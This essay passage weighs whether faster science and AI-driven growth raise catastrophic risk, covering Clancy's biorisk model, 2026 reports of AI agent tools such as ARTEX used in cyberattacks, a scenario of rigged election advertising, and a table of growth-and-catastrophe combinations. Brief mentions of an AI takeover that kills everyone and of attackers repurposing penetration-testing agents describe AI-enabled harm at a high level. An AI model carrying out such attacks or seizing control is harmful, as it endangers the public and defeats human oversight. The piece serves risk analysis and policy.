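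Extinction changes the result because it also destroys everything that would have come later. Clancy's figures imply that, under the experts' forecasts, an extra year of science is worth about 0.022 years, or eight days, of everyone's present wellbeing. It also adds a 0.023 percent chance of losing the long-run future. The benefit and the risk are equal if that future is worth 0.022/0.00023, or about 95 years. Anyone who expects humanity to flourish for longer than that would rather slow science down. Under the superforecasters' estimates, the break-even value is at least 19,000 years.

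Clancy thinks the superforecasters are probably right. The participants who best predicted other people's answers also gave lower risks. In an earlier study, experts' middle estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but apparently only one took place. He admits such evidence is scant, and only 14 biosecurity experts contributed to the tournament figures.

His overall estimate multiplies three judgments:

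- a 25 percent chance that the experts are right
- a 50 percent chance that the discoveries needed for such weapons have not yet been made
- a 50 percent chance that faster science cannot reduce the danger

This gives about a 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction. A 6 percent chance of facing the extinction risk the experts estimate averages out to 0.0014 percent a year. If faster science did not otherwise affect the chance of extinction, slowing it would still be better for anyone who values the long-run future at more than roughly 2,000 years of present wellbeing. Clancy acknowledges that the bad cases could dominate the decision, but he declines to do the full calculation because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience.

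The slow spread of technology keeps growth modest, but it also worsens the trade-off between benefits and danger. In the model, the danger arrives as soon as someone invents the technology, while the benefits come only once it reaches ordinary people, so slow adoption delays the benefits but not the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise exclude deliberate misuse from their argument that AI will spread gradually.

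Faster science could also improve defences. About 5 percent of new papers published after May 2020 concerned Covid, a field in which almost no one had worked before. But in the interview *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, Clancy points out that AIDS took a long time to bring under control and that the research behind the mRNA vaccines began decades before Covid. In his model, the dangerous period has a 2 percent chance each year of giving way to a new era, so it lasts 50 years on average. Starting it a year early therefore adds about 2 percent to people's exposure. To offset this, the extra year of science would have to cut the yearly extinction risk permanently by 2 percent, whereas a normal year of science cuts ordinary mortality risk by about 0.26 percent.

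Clancy considers only biological dangers and leaves out any risk from AI itself. The forecasts he uses also predate today's AI, which may have made the relevant skills easier to acquire.

### Cyberattacks in an ordinary economy

Misuse of AI increased in the autumn of 2026 while the American economy grew at about its usual rate. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports on *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning that Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, published on 24 November. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using agent software that security firms had designed to test their clients' defences, and running it on cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC stressed that the weaknesses were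 old and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

The most prominent of these tools is ARTEX. The FBI found that it can take an intruder from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours, according to Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı*. One attack, on a South Korean financial institution, reportedly exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. In another warning on 5 December, the FBI said hackers had been using AI since at least October to carry out several stages of an intrusion with limited human involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. Their targets included critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement.

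None of this is a catastrophe, but it shows that serious misuse can happen without an economic boom. Growth figures are also a poor measure of such damage. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* puts the cost of all malicious cyber activity to British organisations, with or without AI, at almost $20 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of GDP. Losing that share of output every year would not change the growth rate. If the loss doubled, growth would fall by half a point for one year and then recover, although the country would stay poorer.

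The size of the recent increase in attacks is uncertain. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and judged 80 of them nationally significant, but that count ends just before the rise began. The agency expects the threat to grow, and thinks AI-powered malware will likely be used in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December, warned that progress in the leading models changes the risk for every organisation.

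### Severe harm without superintelligence

In *A Medium Scenario*, no AI takes over and nobody builds a superintelligence, but few people would call the result safe. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues imagine a social network that generates videos and artificial friends for each user. By the summer of 2027, 46 percent of Americans aged 25 to 30 have no close human friends. In the 2028 election, the network's owner sells extremely effective advertising to one candidate and ineffective advertising to the other, and ignores a court order to treat them equally. Unemployment reaches 25 percent by the end of 2029, and a small group of company owners holds much of the power.

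In the story, AI's limited intelligence protects people from the largest disasters but not from smaller ones. Terrorists use AI too, but it is not capable enough to design a biological weapon that kills more than a handful of people. AI is also good at defending against cyberattacks, the worst of which blacks out an area the size of Nevada for two days.

The story's economy grows by 20 percent a year, but some of these harms could occur without such growth. Mass unemployment is the least likely to, since replacing a quarter of the workforce with cheaper machines should raise output a great deal. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, too, unemployment rises sharply only in the extreme case. Addictive media and rigged political advertising don't depend on rapid growth. A free video service, for example, can take up hours of someone's day and add almost nothing to GDP.

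### Could faster growth be safer?

Explosive growth would not necessarily end in disaster either. Clancy describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which a larger economy creates more danger each year, but faster growth also makes society rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner. To use invented numbers, a slowly growing world that faces a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year for 50 years has a total risk of 9.5 percent. If faster growth doubled the yearly risk but ended the dangerous period after 15 years, the total would be 5.8 percent.

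The tournament forecasts loosely fit this pattern. Clancy calculates that the experts put the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of humanity at 0.18 percent in the 2020s, 0.41 percent between 2030 and 2050, and 0.13 percent later in the century. If science causes the later drop, reaching it sooner would save lives.

The argument is weaker for an AI takeover, where the danger may come from building one particular system before anyone knows how to control it. Building that system sooner would leave less time to prepare, however rich society had become.

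### Policies for all four combinations

Growth and catastrophe can combine in four ways:

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary growth** | AI remains a tool, as in Sytsma's Tool World | Someone releases an engineered virus in a world that has otherwise followed past trends, as in Clancy's model |
| **Explosive growth** | Safe agents do most of the work, as in the fastest runs of Agent World, where safety is an assumption | AI helps to build a robot economy and then kills everyone, as in one ending of *AI 2027* |

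Severe social harm can occur in any of the four cells. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues' story falls in the lower-left cell if "explosive" means growth of at least 20 percent a year.

Some policies, most clearly basic cybersecurity, are worth having in every scenario. ITPro reports that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* summarises the NCSC's advice, which is mostly to find out which systems are exposed to the internet, close or strengthen them, and limit how many requests each account can make. These measures also help against human attackers.

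Pandemic defences such as early detection and rapid vaccine production would also be valuable even if nobody ever engineered a virus. The superforecasters gave a 3.6 percent chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100, close to the 4 percent they gave for an engineered one. Unemployment support that expands automatically when people lose their jobs costs little if AI replaces few workers. Independent testing of unreleased AI models is also fairly cheap, and it can reveal dangerous abilities that would not show up in economic statistics.

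Slowing all of science is harder to justify, because it makes sense only if the danger is near the experts' estimates and people place a high value on the distant future. Clancy recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals and pursuing both. Emergency plans that start only when GDP growth passes some threshold are also a poor choice, since they would never take effect if growth stayed ordinary until the catastrophe.
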